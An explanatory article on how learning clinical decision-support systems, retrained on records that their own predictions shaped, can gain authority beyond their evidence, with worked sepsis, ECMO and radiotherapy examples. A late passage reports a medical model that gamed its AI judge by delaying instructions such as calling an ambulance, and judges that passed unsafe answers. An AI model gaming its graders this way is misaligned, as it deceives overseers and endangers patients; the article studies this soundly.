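# Feedback loops in learning decision-support systems: how clinical use can increase a system's authority

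## What a learning decision-support system is, and what its authority consists of

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient as they decide what to do. Some of these systems follow rules that people wrote in advance. *Evaluating AI-Enabled Clinical Decision and Diagnostic Support Tools Using Real-World Data* (Zusterzeel, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tool that recommends a dose of anticoagulant based on a measure of how quickly a patient's blood clots. Other systems use machine learning. A program searches old patient records for patterns that link what clinicians could see early to what happened later, and the resulting model applies those patterns to new patients.

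The system can keep learning after a hospital installs it, because developers can use new patient records to change the model. Unlike the old records, the new ones may describe care that the system's advice influenced. If the hospital judges the system by these records and gives it more authority because it did well on them, its advice will influence even more of the care recorded in the next batch. How serious this is depends on details that are easiest to see in a small invented case with round numbers.

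### One warning system, from first use to third retraining

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, of whom 500 develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A vendor offers a model to predict which ones will. It takes five years of old records and gives each a label, the recorded outcome or judgement that the model has to predict. Here the label is whether the chart shows a sepsis diagnosis within two days of admission. This can differ from whether the patient had sepsis, because somebody had to suspect the condition, order tests and record the diagnosis. A patient whom nobody investigated is labelled as not having sepsis.

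The finished model estimates a new patient's risk of sepsis, from 0 to 100%, using their age, pulse, temperature and blood results. To turn these risks into warnings, the hospital chooses a threshold of 10%, and the system flags every patient at or above it. The vendor tests the system on records it had kept out of the training data. Scaled to one year's admissions, the system flags 300 of the 500 patients with sepsis and 950 of the 9,500 without it. The false positive rate, the share of patients without the outcome whom the system flags, is therefore 10%.

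Of the 1,250 flags the nurse sees in a year, 950 are false, or about three in four. The false-positive rate looks low by comparison because it divides those 950 by all the patients without sepsis rather than by all the flags. When a condition is rare, the two figures differ widely. Lowering the threshold to 6% would catch 375 of the 500 sepsis cases instead of 300, but it would also double the false flags to 1,900.

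Each threshold gives a different pair of numbers, so developers usually also report a summary, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The invented model has an AUC of 0.85. The AUC measures only ranking, so halving every predicted risk would leave it at 0.85, although the risks would now be badly wrong.

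The check for that error is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the model gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should develop sepsis. Calibration is a property of groups, so it is easy to misread at the bedside. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* illustrates this with 1,000 patients who have a predicted mortality of 90%. About 100 of them will survive, as the model predicts.

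The vendor first runs the system on live data for two months with its flags hidden, a stage that Zusterzeel and colleagues call the silent period. The flags then appear on the ward, and nurses act on about one in five in the first year.

By the end of that year, the model's predicted risks are no longer accurate. The hospital has opened a cancer ward, and among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 30 in 100 now develop sepsis. This common problem is called calibration drift. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) describe how EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, quickly went out of date because patients' outcomes were rapidly improving. Its successor came some 13 years after the original. The invented hospital updates its model sooner, by retraining it on the year's records. An up-to-date model needs the newest records,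 but these are also, as *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) puts it, "contaminated by interventions based on existing scores". Contaminated data, in this sense, are training or test data that the system's own earlier outputs have altered. Some flagged patients received antibiotics early and never developed sepsis, while others were diagnosed because of blood tests that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

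At the second retraining, a year later, the vendor adds clinicians' reactions to the training data, so a nurse's dismissal of a flag becomes a training example. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose this approach for chronic disease care. They work for Altitude, a company that has a system of this kind in use, and they regard an override as an expert's statement of preference, richer than the ratings used to train chatbots. They roughly estimate that 50 clinicians would generate 500,000 to 750,000 such records in six months. They have not yet reported validating the method.

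The model's AUC on the latest records is now 0.90. The model may have become better at finding sepsis, or clinicians may have tested flagged patients more thoroughly than the rest and so diagnosed more sepsis among them. The hospital's quality committee sees the 0.90 and adds the flag to the sepsis protocol, which now requires the nurse to draw blood and start fluids within an hour of the flag appearing. A year later, the vendor retrains the model for the third time, on records in which nearly every flagged patient went through the protocol.

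### Locked and learning systems

If the vendor had not changed the first model, it would have been a locked system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines a locked model in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* as one that gives the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use. A continuously learning system is at the other extreme, since its model changes with each new labelled case.

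The invented system falls between the two, where terminology is inconsistent. Zusterzeel and colleagues class periodically updated tools as locked because they do not change between versions. For feedback, the source of the new data matters more. A learning system is one whose model a person or automatic process changes after deployment, continuously or at intervals, using data from the system's own use. Yearly retraining on such data meets this definition. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, separates learning, when the algorithm works out a change from new cases, from updating, when the changed version goes into use. A hospital can review the change between these two stages. A regulator can also approve a class of changes in advance, through what the FDA calls a predetermined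 change control plan.

Most real models are closer to the locked end. Jenkins and colleagues describe a range from scores that nobody revises to fully dynamic models that adjust to each new patient. In between are EuroSCORE, which its makers revise when they can, and QRISK, a British score for heart disease and stroke that its makers update every year. Jenkins and colleagues favour moving towards the dynamic end, because a static model always lags behind the population it describes. But they acknowledge that a patient whose condition has not changed may then get a different risk estimate a month later. They also note that if a model changes with every case, each version can be tested on only one new patient, so hospitals would have to validate the process that produces the versions instead of any single version. In March 2022 Zusterzeel and colleagues knew of no continuously learning model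 that the FDA had authorized.

### Authority, and what it is not

A system's authority is the weight its output carries in decisions. In the invented hospital, the system's flag had little authority in the first year and a great deal in the fourth. Authority is informal when it comes from clinicians' habits and formal when it comes from rules, protocols or law. *Algorithmic Authority* (2016), a conference panel abstract, defines the term similarly, as the power of algorithms to manage human action.

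Authority differs from accuracy, which is a relation between outputs and labels that a statistician can compute without observing how clinicians use the system. It also differs from trust, which is an attitude, such as a nurse's expectation that the flag is probably right. Reliance is behaviour: how often, or how strongly, people act on the output where they would otherwise have decided differently. Agreement with the output therefore doesn't establish reliance. Singh and colleagues imagine two clinicians who both accept a recommendation to start a heart-failure drug. One is an experienced internist who has checked the patient's kidney function and potassium first. The other accepts 95% of whatever appears on her screen. The log shows two identical acceptances, yet the internist might well have prescribed the drug anyway.

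Philosophers use a more demanding notion, epistemic authority, for someone whose superior position in a field entitles them to tell others what to believe or do. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that accuracy alone cannot confer it. In their view, a doctor's authority comes from a method of inquiry that looks for causes and can give reasons, whereas machine learning finds correlations. They cite the objection that doctors prescribed lithium for years without knowing why it worked, and that good results matter more than explanations. This dispute is about the authority a system deserves, which can differ from the authority it has. In *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, for example, obstetricians and midwives said they would incorporate a reliable system's readings of fetal heart traces into their decisions but keep the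 role of authority for themselves.

Two cases show why none of the other notions can substitute for authority. In the first, clinicians ignore an accurate system. If the nurses in the invented hospital closed every flag unread, the system's AUC would still be 0.85, but it would have almost no authority. Real hospitals can come close to this. Singh and colleagues cite a review of medication alerts in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of them, depending on the study. Many of those alerts were presumably poor, so the figures do not prove that clinicians ignored good advice. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* provides stronger evidence. It reports that clinicians at one site had lost trust in the alerts because of false alarms and the number of alerts, and overrode most or all of them whether or not they were helpful.

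In the opposite case, a protocol makes a mediocre system binding. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. Under the protocol, she was due to receive rapid intravenous fluids. Her nurse, Adam Hart, saw a dialysis catheter and refused because he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but a physician who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. This is Hart's account. The hospital would not discuss the case, and its spokesperson said AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, a cancer nurse at a California hospital was sure that her patient's leukaemia had triggered a false sepsis alert, but the rules required her to follow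 the protocol unless a physician approved an exception.

Another Californian nurse told Scientific American that about half the alerts from his hospital's monitoring team were false, and that policy required staff to evaluate every one. His employer replied that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams. Half is not a bad share for a rare condition, by the arithmetic above. But the nurse had to answer each alert whatever he thought of it, so the alerts had considerable authority even though his trust in them was low and their accuracy was open to argument.

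### A scale of authority

One can rank formal authority by what it costs a clinician to depart from the output.

| Level | To depart from the output, the clinician must | The sepsis flag at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Information | do nothing in particular | A risk figure appears in the chart |
| Default | undo a choice already in place | An order for blood tests appears ready-ticked |
| Justified override | give a reason or obtain approval first | The protocol starts unless a physician agrees to stop it |
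| Action without review | intervene afterwards, if she learns of it at all | The system places the order itself |

Hospital software already contains most of these levels. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* distinguishes passive alerts, which a prescriber can ignore, from soft stops, which she has to close, and hard stops, which block the prescription until she responds. It also describes forms with the quantity already filled in, typically as three, five or seven days' supply. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, some hard stops are lifted only after a call to a pharmacist or specialist. An example of the top level, from the FDA's glossary, is a product that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports with no radiologist involved.

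Regulators use a coarser scale, on which software may inform clinical management, drive it, or treat or diagnose outright. In its 2019 paper, the FDA anticipated that a modification might move a product up this scale, from "an aid in diagnosis" to a "definitive diagnosis". Regulators were therefore considering early on that a system's standing could rise with successive versions.

A system's place on the scale determines how hard it is to disagree with, but clinicians may still disagree often. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about blood pressure in kidney disease that came with a pre-checked order. Clinicians overrode more than half of the alerts, and when they accepted the default order, they signed it only about a third of the time. Conversely, a system that only provides information has nearly the force of an order when a clinician accepts 95%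 of what it shows her.

### The learning health system

Many people in medicine want the circle from care to records and back, so that each patient's care improves the next patient's. The Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, began to promote the "learning health system" in 2007. Its 2013 definition, which *Clarifying the concept of a learning health system for healthcare delivery organizations* quotes, describes a system that builds best practice into the delivery of care, involves patients and families throughout, and has "new knowledge captured as an integral by-product of the delivery experience".

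There is good reason to want systems that learn from clinical practice. *Charting progress in learning health systems* reports that even in the most developed countries, less than two-thirds of care follows evidence-based guidelines, and about a tenth involves harm from the care itself or some other adverse event. Hospitals accumulate records of what they tried and how it turned out, but mostly leave them unused. In the foreword to Matheny, Thadaney Israni and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2022), Jonathan Perlin and Reed Tuckson describe a "virtuous cycle" in which data from every encounter enter a "collective memory" that guides later care, with AI as the most promising means of drawing knowledge from it. They also warn that an algorithm that learns from biased data may take the bias for the norm.

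Jenkins and colleagues place their dynamic models inside this ideal and call the result a learning prediction system. Singh and colleagues describe a commercial advantage of such learning. In their "data flywheel", better recommendations lead to fewer but more informative overrides, which improve the recommendations further, so a company with a year's head start has an advantage that grows over time.

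### The argument that authority can outgrow its evidence

The worry about learning systems takes the same cycle and follows what happens to the evidence as it turns. It has five premises.

1. Use leaves records. Each patient whom the system scores adds to the data from which developers can retrain and test it.
2. Retraining on those records makes the system better, or makes it look better.
3. Better measured results raise clinicians' reliance on the system and its formal standing.
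4. Greater reliance makes more of the later records the system's own product.
5. Independent checking, with evidence that the system has not influenced, does not keep pace.

Therefore the system's authority can outgrow the evidence for it.

The second premise is deliberately an either-or, because a committee that sees the AUC rise from 0.85 to 0.90 will respond the same way whether the model has improved or the records have come to match it. Singh and colleagues, who advocate learning from overrides, describe how apparent improvement could be misleading. Suppose clinicians in an organization habitually refer too few patients to heart specialists. They override the system's referral advice, the model learns to give it less often, and the overrides stop. The override rate is now low and the model is internally consistent, but patients who need a specialist go unflagged. A prediction can also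 help to bring about the outcome it predicts.

Flag counts in the invented hospital illustrate the fourth premise. In the first year, nurses acted on about 250 of 1,250 flags, which left about 1,000 records of flagged patients who received the usual care. Once the protocol is in force, there are almost no such records. The hospital has more data than ever, but hardly any of it shows what happens to a flagged patient when nobody responds to the flag.

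The first four premises describe a loop, which is harmless as long as someone keeps measuring the system from outside it. The argument therefore depends on the fifth premise. Because of that premise, the conclusion is about evidence rather than quality. The system might deserve all of its authority, but the hospital would have no good way to tell.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) made an early version of this argument in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*. They assume a machine that is better than physicians at some diagnosis, and argue that malpractice law will then oblige hospitals to use it and put doctors who overrule it at grave legal risk. In time, they expect, most outcomes in the databases will follow from the machine's own conclusions. If it consistently gets some set of symptoms wrong and physicians act on the error, they ask, where would data suggesting a different diagnosis come from?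 Their argument depends on a superior machine and a legal duty to use it, whereas the five premises require only a machine that scores well when measured and a hospital committee that reads the measurements.

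## How predictions change the records they are later trained on

The argument assumes that using a system leaves records (its first premise) and that greater reliance on the system makes more of those records products of the system (its fourth). How far each premise holds depends on how a prediction affects the records. A prediction can change a patient's treatment and therefore the patient's outcome. It can determine who gets a test, and patients who aren't tested have no result for the system to learn from. It can also influence what a clinician writes in the chart, or what another AI system writes there on the clinician's behalf.

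*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) distinguishes loops in which a decision affects the outcome before anyone observes it from loops in which a decision affects which cases enter the training or test data. In this classification, a changed outcome creates a loop only if developers use that outcome again, for instance to retrain the model. There is no loop of the second kind if every case enters the data regardless of the decision.

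Changes in treatment, testing and writing can all cause label inversion, meaning a recorded outcome that differs from what it would have been without the system. For example, the invented hospital's contaminated records include patients whom early antibiotics kept from developing sepsis, and patients whose sepsis was found only because a flag prompted a blood test. Their charts don't show the inversion, because a chart records only what happened with the system in use.

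### Changing the treatment

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gave an early warning about systems that learn continuously. Its example is a system that predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative instead of curative treatment, which reinforces what the system had learned. Doctors faced the same problem before AI. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that once clinicians judge a treatment futile and withdraw it, the patient usually dies, and the data then seem to confirm their judgment. AI adds a machine that learns from the outcomes of its own decisions, possibly across many hospitals.

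*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases in which feedback has opposite effects. In one, a hospital rations ECMO, a treatment that uses an external artificial lung to put oxygen into the blood, by offering it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model, trained on records from 2015 to 2020, predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. He doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do others like him. When the developers retrain the model on records from the next five years, it predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

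This can happen even if the original model made no error. Suppose that 9 in 100 of these patients used to survive, and that all of the survivors would have died without ECMO. Then a prediction of 9% was correct, and a prediction of 0% is also correct for a hospital that no longer offers them the treatment. The mistake is in the rule, which treats a low chance of survival as a low chance of benefit. ECMO might save fewer than 9 in 100 patients with a 60% chance of survival, if most of them would have lived without it. Balcarcel and colleagues contrast the transplant patients with people who have end-stage heart failure and cannot receive a new heart, for whom ECMO may be futile. They also note that if ECMO technology improved, the hospital would not find out that transplant patients could now benefit.

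A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely because people act on it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. In the invented hundred, the prophecy is transformative for the nine patients whose deaths the rule causes. It is operative for the other 91, who would have died on ECMO as well, so their labels are the same as they would have been with treatment. The hospital sees only a hundred untreated patients who died, so it can't tell the two groups apart. An operative prophecy therefore prevents the hospital from learning, even though it harms no one directly.

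In Balcarcel and colleagues' other case, a model predicts which patients with sepsis on a general ward will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond to the alarm with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not drop. The alarm was right, but anyone who later compares predictions with outcomes will count it as false. This is a self-defeating prediction, meaning that people's response to it makes the predicted outcome less likely. If 60 in 100 flagged patients would have had low blood pressure without treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases, a perfectly calibrated model will seem to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, and more effective treatment would make the apparent error larger.

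Self-defeating predictions are a problem for the argument that authority outgrows evidence. They contaminate the records as much as self-fulfilling ones do, but they lower the system's measured accuracy, so Balcarcel and colleagues expect clinicians to lose trust in it. In that case, the feedback loop reduces authority that the system had earned. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest checking how consistently clinicians followed the model, since poor accuracy combined with high adherence could be a sign of success. It could also be a sign that clinicians are following a bad model, and adherence alone can't distinguish the two.

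*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews the literature on performative prediction, the general theory of predictions that change the data they are later judged or trained on. Its two clinical examples have the same structure as the ones above. A high predicted risk of readmission triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, whereas a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw the treatment that might have prevented it. Whether a prediction defeats or fulfils itself depends roughly on whether it directs effective help towards or away from patients expected to do badly.

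### When harm raises the score

In the ECMO case, the model's forecast causes the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can make patients worse off while its AUC stays the same or goes up.

One example is palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A medical centre has been treating everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation than slow-growing ones, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and continues to treat those who don't.

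Numbers make the effect on the AUC visible. Take 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Suppose that 60 of the slow group survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while in the fast group 40 survive with it and 20 without. As van Amsterdam and colleagues show, when a model sorts patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares:

AUC = ½ × (share of survivors whom the model expected to do well + share of the dead whom it expected to do badly)

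While the centre treats everyone, 100 patients survive, 60 of them in the slow group, and 100 die, 60 of them in the fast group. The slow group's share of survivors and the fast group's share of deaths are both 0.60, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, 80 survive, 60 of them in the slow group, and 120 die, 80 of them in the fast group. The shares rise to 0.75 and 0.67 and the AUC to 0.71, so the model predicts who will die more accurately, even though 20 more patients die.

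Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group of patients has worse expected outcomes under the new policy than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. The second definition is broader than the usual one because it also covers models that change nothing and models that help. In their main theorem, they prove that a model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling even in a very simple setting. In that setting, doctors previously treated everyone or no one. The model adds one new yes-or-no feature (such as fast or slow growth), and doctors now treat only patients whose prediction is above some threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

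The proof relies on treatment changing for only one of the two groups. If a helpful treatment goes only to patients with a good prognosis, either these patients have just gained it and do even better, or the others have just lost it and do even worse. Both changes widen the gap between the groups, which raises the AUC. The result doesn't depend on how good the model was to begin with, so a high AUC on historical data doesn't prevent it.

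The same reasoning gives a table of what a change in the AUC means.

| Who gets treated under the model | Who got treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

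In each row, the AUC rises if the outcomes of the group whose treatment changed move away from the other group's, and falls if they move closer. In the top row, radiotherapy, the group with the poor prognosis lost its treatment, so a rising AUC means that this group is doing worse. The bottom row is the most similar to a sepsis alarm. High-risk patients gain a treatment, and if it works their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients, which lowers the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this "beneficial self-defeating", and they worry that hospitals will withdraw good policies because the AUC has fallen.

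The invented hospital's AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.90, but the bottom row of the table does not establish that its sepsis flag does harm. The hospital's doctors already treated some patients for sepsis before the flag existed, and its model uses many features. The vendor also retrained the model between the two measurements, whereas the theorem concerns a single deployment of an unchanged model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for working out afterwards whether a model that nobody had properly evaluated did damage. Still, the committee cannot infer from the higher AUC that patients are better off.

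Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data. They ran a numerical experiment in which they varied the size of the treatment effect and how much it differed between the two groups. They kept only treatments that help on average and still found harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme effects, some with AUC gains of more than 0.1. So the problem doesn't require far-fetched assumptions, but the experiment doesn't show how many hospital models have it.

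### Why a model that stays calibrated has changed nothing

A calibration check would have revealed the harm in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% now do. But a sepsis alarm that saved lives would fail the same check, because fewer patients would fall ill than it predicted.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues turn this into a second theorem. A model calibrated on the historical records will also be calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment makes no difference. If the prediction for a group was right before deployment and is still right afterwards, then the group's outcome rate hasn't changed, so the new policy has had no effect on outcomes. Developers who show that a model meant to improve treatment is "still well calibrated in use" have therefore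 shown that it didn't change outcomes. A model that only helps a hospital plan its beds could stay calibrated and still be useful.

The theorem depends on its simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and each predicted risk therefore belongs to exactly one kind of patient. A real model gives many kinds of patients the same predicted risk, such as 30%. If treatment lowered the risk to 20% for half of these patients and raised it to 40% for the other half, the average would still be 30%. The model would look calibrated even though its use had helped some patients and hurt others.

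It also matters that the earlier policy was uniform. If doctors used to treat everyone or no one, a policy that depends on the feature must change somebody's treatment. If they already based treatment on tumour growth, the model might reproduce their decisions, and lasting calibration would be unsurprising. The proof also assumes a fixed mix of patients. Real hospitals change in many ways at once, and a new drug could cancel out a model's harm, which is one reason van Amsterdam and colleagues distrust comparisons of outcomes before and after deployment.

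In a learning system, retraining removes even this imperfect warning. Once the vendor retrains the radiotherapy model on the new records, the model predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. This matches their actual survival rate, so the calibration is perfect again.

### Deciding who gets tested

A prediction can also distort the records by changing who gets tested, even if it doesn't affect anyone's health. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) call this label selection in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*. They used Stanford records to build three models that predict the results of common blood tests (hematocrit, troponin I and sodium), so that doctors could skip tests whose results were nearly certain. They trained each model on 40,000 tests ordered between 2015 and 2018 and evaluated it on 10,000 from 2020.

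They then simulated an alert telling doctors not to order the predictable tests. Skipped tests produce no labels, so the records lose the cases the model was surest about and keep the harder ones. In the simulation, the AUC measured on these records was up to 20% below the true AUC, and the gap grew as the system showed more alerts, as the fourth premise predicts. But the error made the system look worse than it was. Corbin and colleagues worry that a data science team would mistake this for deterioration and scrap a working tool.

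To see which measures become inaccurate and when, they also created artificial patients and a model that gave each patient's exact risk. The model's true AUC was 0.84. The measured AUC was 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to have labels, and 0.91 when easy cases were. Calibration remained correct both times because, among patients with the same predicted risk, whether a patient had a label was unrelated to whether they were ill.

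The pattern reversed when selection depended on the outcome itself. If all the sick patients had labels but only half of the healthy ones did, the AUC was still 0.84, because removing healthy patients at random doesn't change how well the model ranks the sick above the healthy. But the model appeared to underestimate everyone's risk. Corbin and colleagues add that a model fitted to these records would look well calibrated but give the wrong risks.

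At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the testing did change, and the model's score rose. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that looks for delirium, a sudden state of confusion, in patients aged 60 and over. Before the hospital had any model, the team assessed every eligible patient once. Since early 2023, a model has scored patients daily, and the team gives priority to those it marks as high-risk. The median monthly share of assessments that found delirium rose from 4.4% to 17.2%. The model's AUC was 0.94 in live use, compared with 0.82 on historical test data.

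The live figure covers 19,615 admissions, but the team assessed patients in only 3,031 admissions during those 13 months. Friedman and colleagues do not explain in their main text how they labelled the rest. They report that the model caught 83% of delirium cases and correctly cleared 90% of patients without delirium, and that 19% of its flags were right. Across 19,615 admissions, these three figures are consistent only if roughly 500 to 600 patients were labelled delirious. The assessors found delirium in 519 of the admissions they assessed, so the team seems to have labelled nearly all the unassessed patients as not delirious.

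If so, the 0.94 is partly due to the testing policy. If nobody assessed a confused patient because their score was low, that score would be counted as a correct prediction. Some of the increase may have other causes, since the patients and the hospital's data also changed over the years. The new policy did help the team find delirium. They identified 519 cases in 3,031 admissions, compared with 184 in 3,992 during an earlier period of the same length.

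The same effect could explain the better score in the invented hospital. Its first model flagged 300 of 500 sepsis patients, or 60%. Suppose that nurses, busy responding to flags, now miss half of the 200 cases that the system doesn't flag. The charts then contain only 400 cases, 300 of them flagged, so the measured detection rate rises to 75% even though the model hasn't changed.

Randomized trials show directly that displaying a prediction changes who gets a diagnosis. In one trial, an algorithm read electrocardiograms for signs of a low ejection fraction, which means that the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that the trial included 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Clinicians who saw the algorithm's results diagnosed low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients,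 compared with 1.6% under usual care. The use of echocardiograms, the ultrasound scans that confirm the condition, did not differ significantly. Because teams were randomly assigned to see the results, the extra diagnoses, about one for every 200 patients, are label inversions measured at the group level. They are presumably also improvements, since most of these patients had a weak heart that usual care would have missed.

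Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial on hospital wards in Taiwan, reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. New diagnoses again increased while the number of echocardiograms did not, this time because alerts led to more consultations with cardiologists. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026) review both trials in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* and note that roughly half of the flagged patients received no workup.

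When nobody investigates a flagged patient, the system has less influence on the record. But it may also look less accurate than it is, because developers who treat missing diagnoses as healthy patients will count these cases as false alarms. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial of screening for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors diagnosed the condition or a related one in 5.6% of high-risk patients in the screening group and 4.9% in the control group, a difference that chance could explain. Among the high-risk patients who took the test, the figure was 9.4%. Patients who accept a test may differ from those who don't, so the test may not account for the whole gap. Still, a developer who trained a model on these records would be training it to predict partly who has an irregular heartbeat and partly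 who took the test.

These results qualify the first premise, because more use doesn't automatically produce more evidence. Every patient the system scores adds a row to the database, but for many of them the label is missing or is a guess. The hospital often learns least about the patients the system rated low-risk.

### Writing the record

A model's inputs and labels can both come from what people write. The Mount Sinai model uses nurses' and doctors' notes from a 12-hour window, and its most important input is how well the patient knows who and where they are and what day it is. A nurse who sees a patient marked as high-risk might ask more questions and write down more signs of confusion, which would raise the next day's score. This could happen without a new treatment or a formal assessment, though Friedman and colleagues report no test for it.

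When a label is an expert's judgement, a system can change the label by influencing the expert. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. If a developer used such readings as labels, the system would learn its own errors from records attributed to radiologists. Training on overrides, as Singh and colleagues propose, has a related weakness, because a clinician's response to a recommendation always depends on that recommendation.

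AI now also writes much of the chart. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and one vendor's system does this for more than a million encounters a week. Clinicians cannot check so much text closely, so developers use AI judges, which are models that grade another system's output against written criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish between a judge that only reports on quality, a judge whose scores decide which version of a system is deployed, and a judge that supplies the labels or rewards for training. They argue that a judge in either of the last two roles has become part of the intervention it was supposed to measure.

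They imagine a scribe that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The judge's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions, so the note passes. If the team then keeps whichever version of the scribe scores highest, or retrains it on the judge's verdicts, the omission may become more common while the scores improve. Adding the missing criterion might not be enough. In a test of eight judge designs, the judges could hardly tell a complete note from the same note with a fact removed, though they were good at detecting added or altered facts. Omissions are a particular problem for a learning system because the notes used to train a later model contain no evidence that the doctor gave the instruction.

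Other results that Abou Mrad and colleagues collect suggest that judges can be lenient and erratic. In an evaluation of decision support for children's care, when judges were asked for a simple pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

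One medical model trained on such scores learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and to make up the lost points with additional advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in its training. Abou Mrad and colleagues caution that several of their claims rest mainly on preprints, and this study did not measure harm to patients.

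Developers have already trained several clinical models on judges' scores, and in two reports clinicians rated the results without knowing which system had produced them. But Abou Mrad and colleagues found no study that followed a model trained on judges' labels and a model trained on clinicians' labels into use and compared them on clinical measures independent of the judge. The closest, ClinAlign, compared grading criteria that physicians had revised with criteria that software had drafted, but only on benchmarks. A fair test would give both models the same starting point, cases and number of labels, so that only the source of the labels differed. A hospital that buys a finished product cannot build the matching model, so Abou Mrad and colleagues advise it to ask the vendor where the training labels came from.

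## What repeated retraining settles on, worked through with numbers

Developers retrain a learning system many times, and each model helps produce the records they use to train the next. Researchers in performative prediction study where such a sequence leads. The predictions might approach the truth, settle on a wrong value or never settle.

### Retraining as a repeated step

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the theory its present form. It treats retraining as a single step that developers repeat. In each step, a hospital uses a model, that use produces records, and the developers deploy the model with the smallest average error on those records. A stable point is a model that this step leaves unchanged. No other model has a smaller average error on the records produced by the stable model's use, so someone who looks only at those records has no reason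 to replace it.

A stable point need not exist. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always 0 if the prediction is ½ or more and always 1 if it is less. Retraining then gives predictions of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on without end. To exclude such jumps, they assume that similar models lead to similar data. They prove that retraining closes in on a single stable point if

(shift in the data per unit of change in the model) × (change in the slope of the error per unit of shift in the data) ÷ (curvature of the error) < 1

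Curvature is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. The shallower the error curve, the further a slight change in the data can move its lowest point. If the left-hand side is 0.5, two different models will be at most half as far apart after one retraining each, and at most a quarter as far apart after two. Retraining doesn't move a stable point, so every other model gets closer to it with each retraining.

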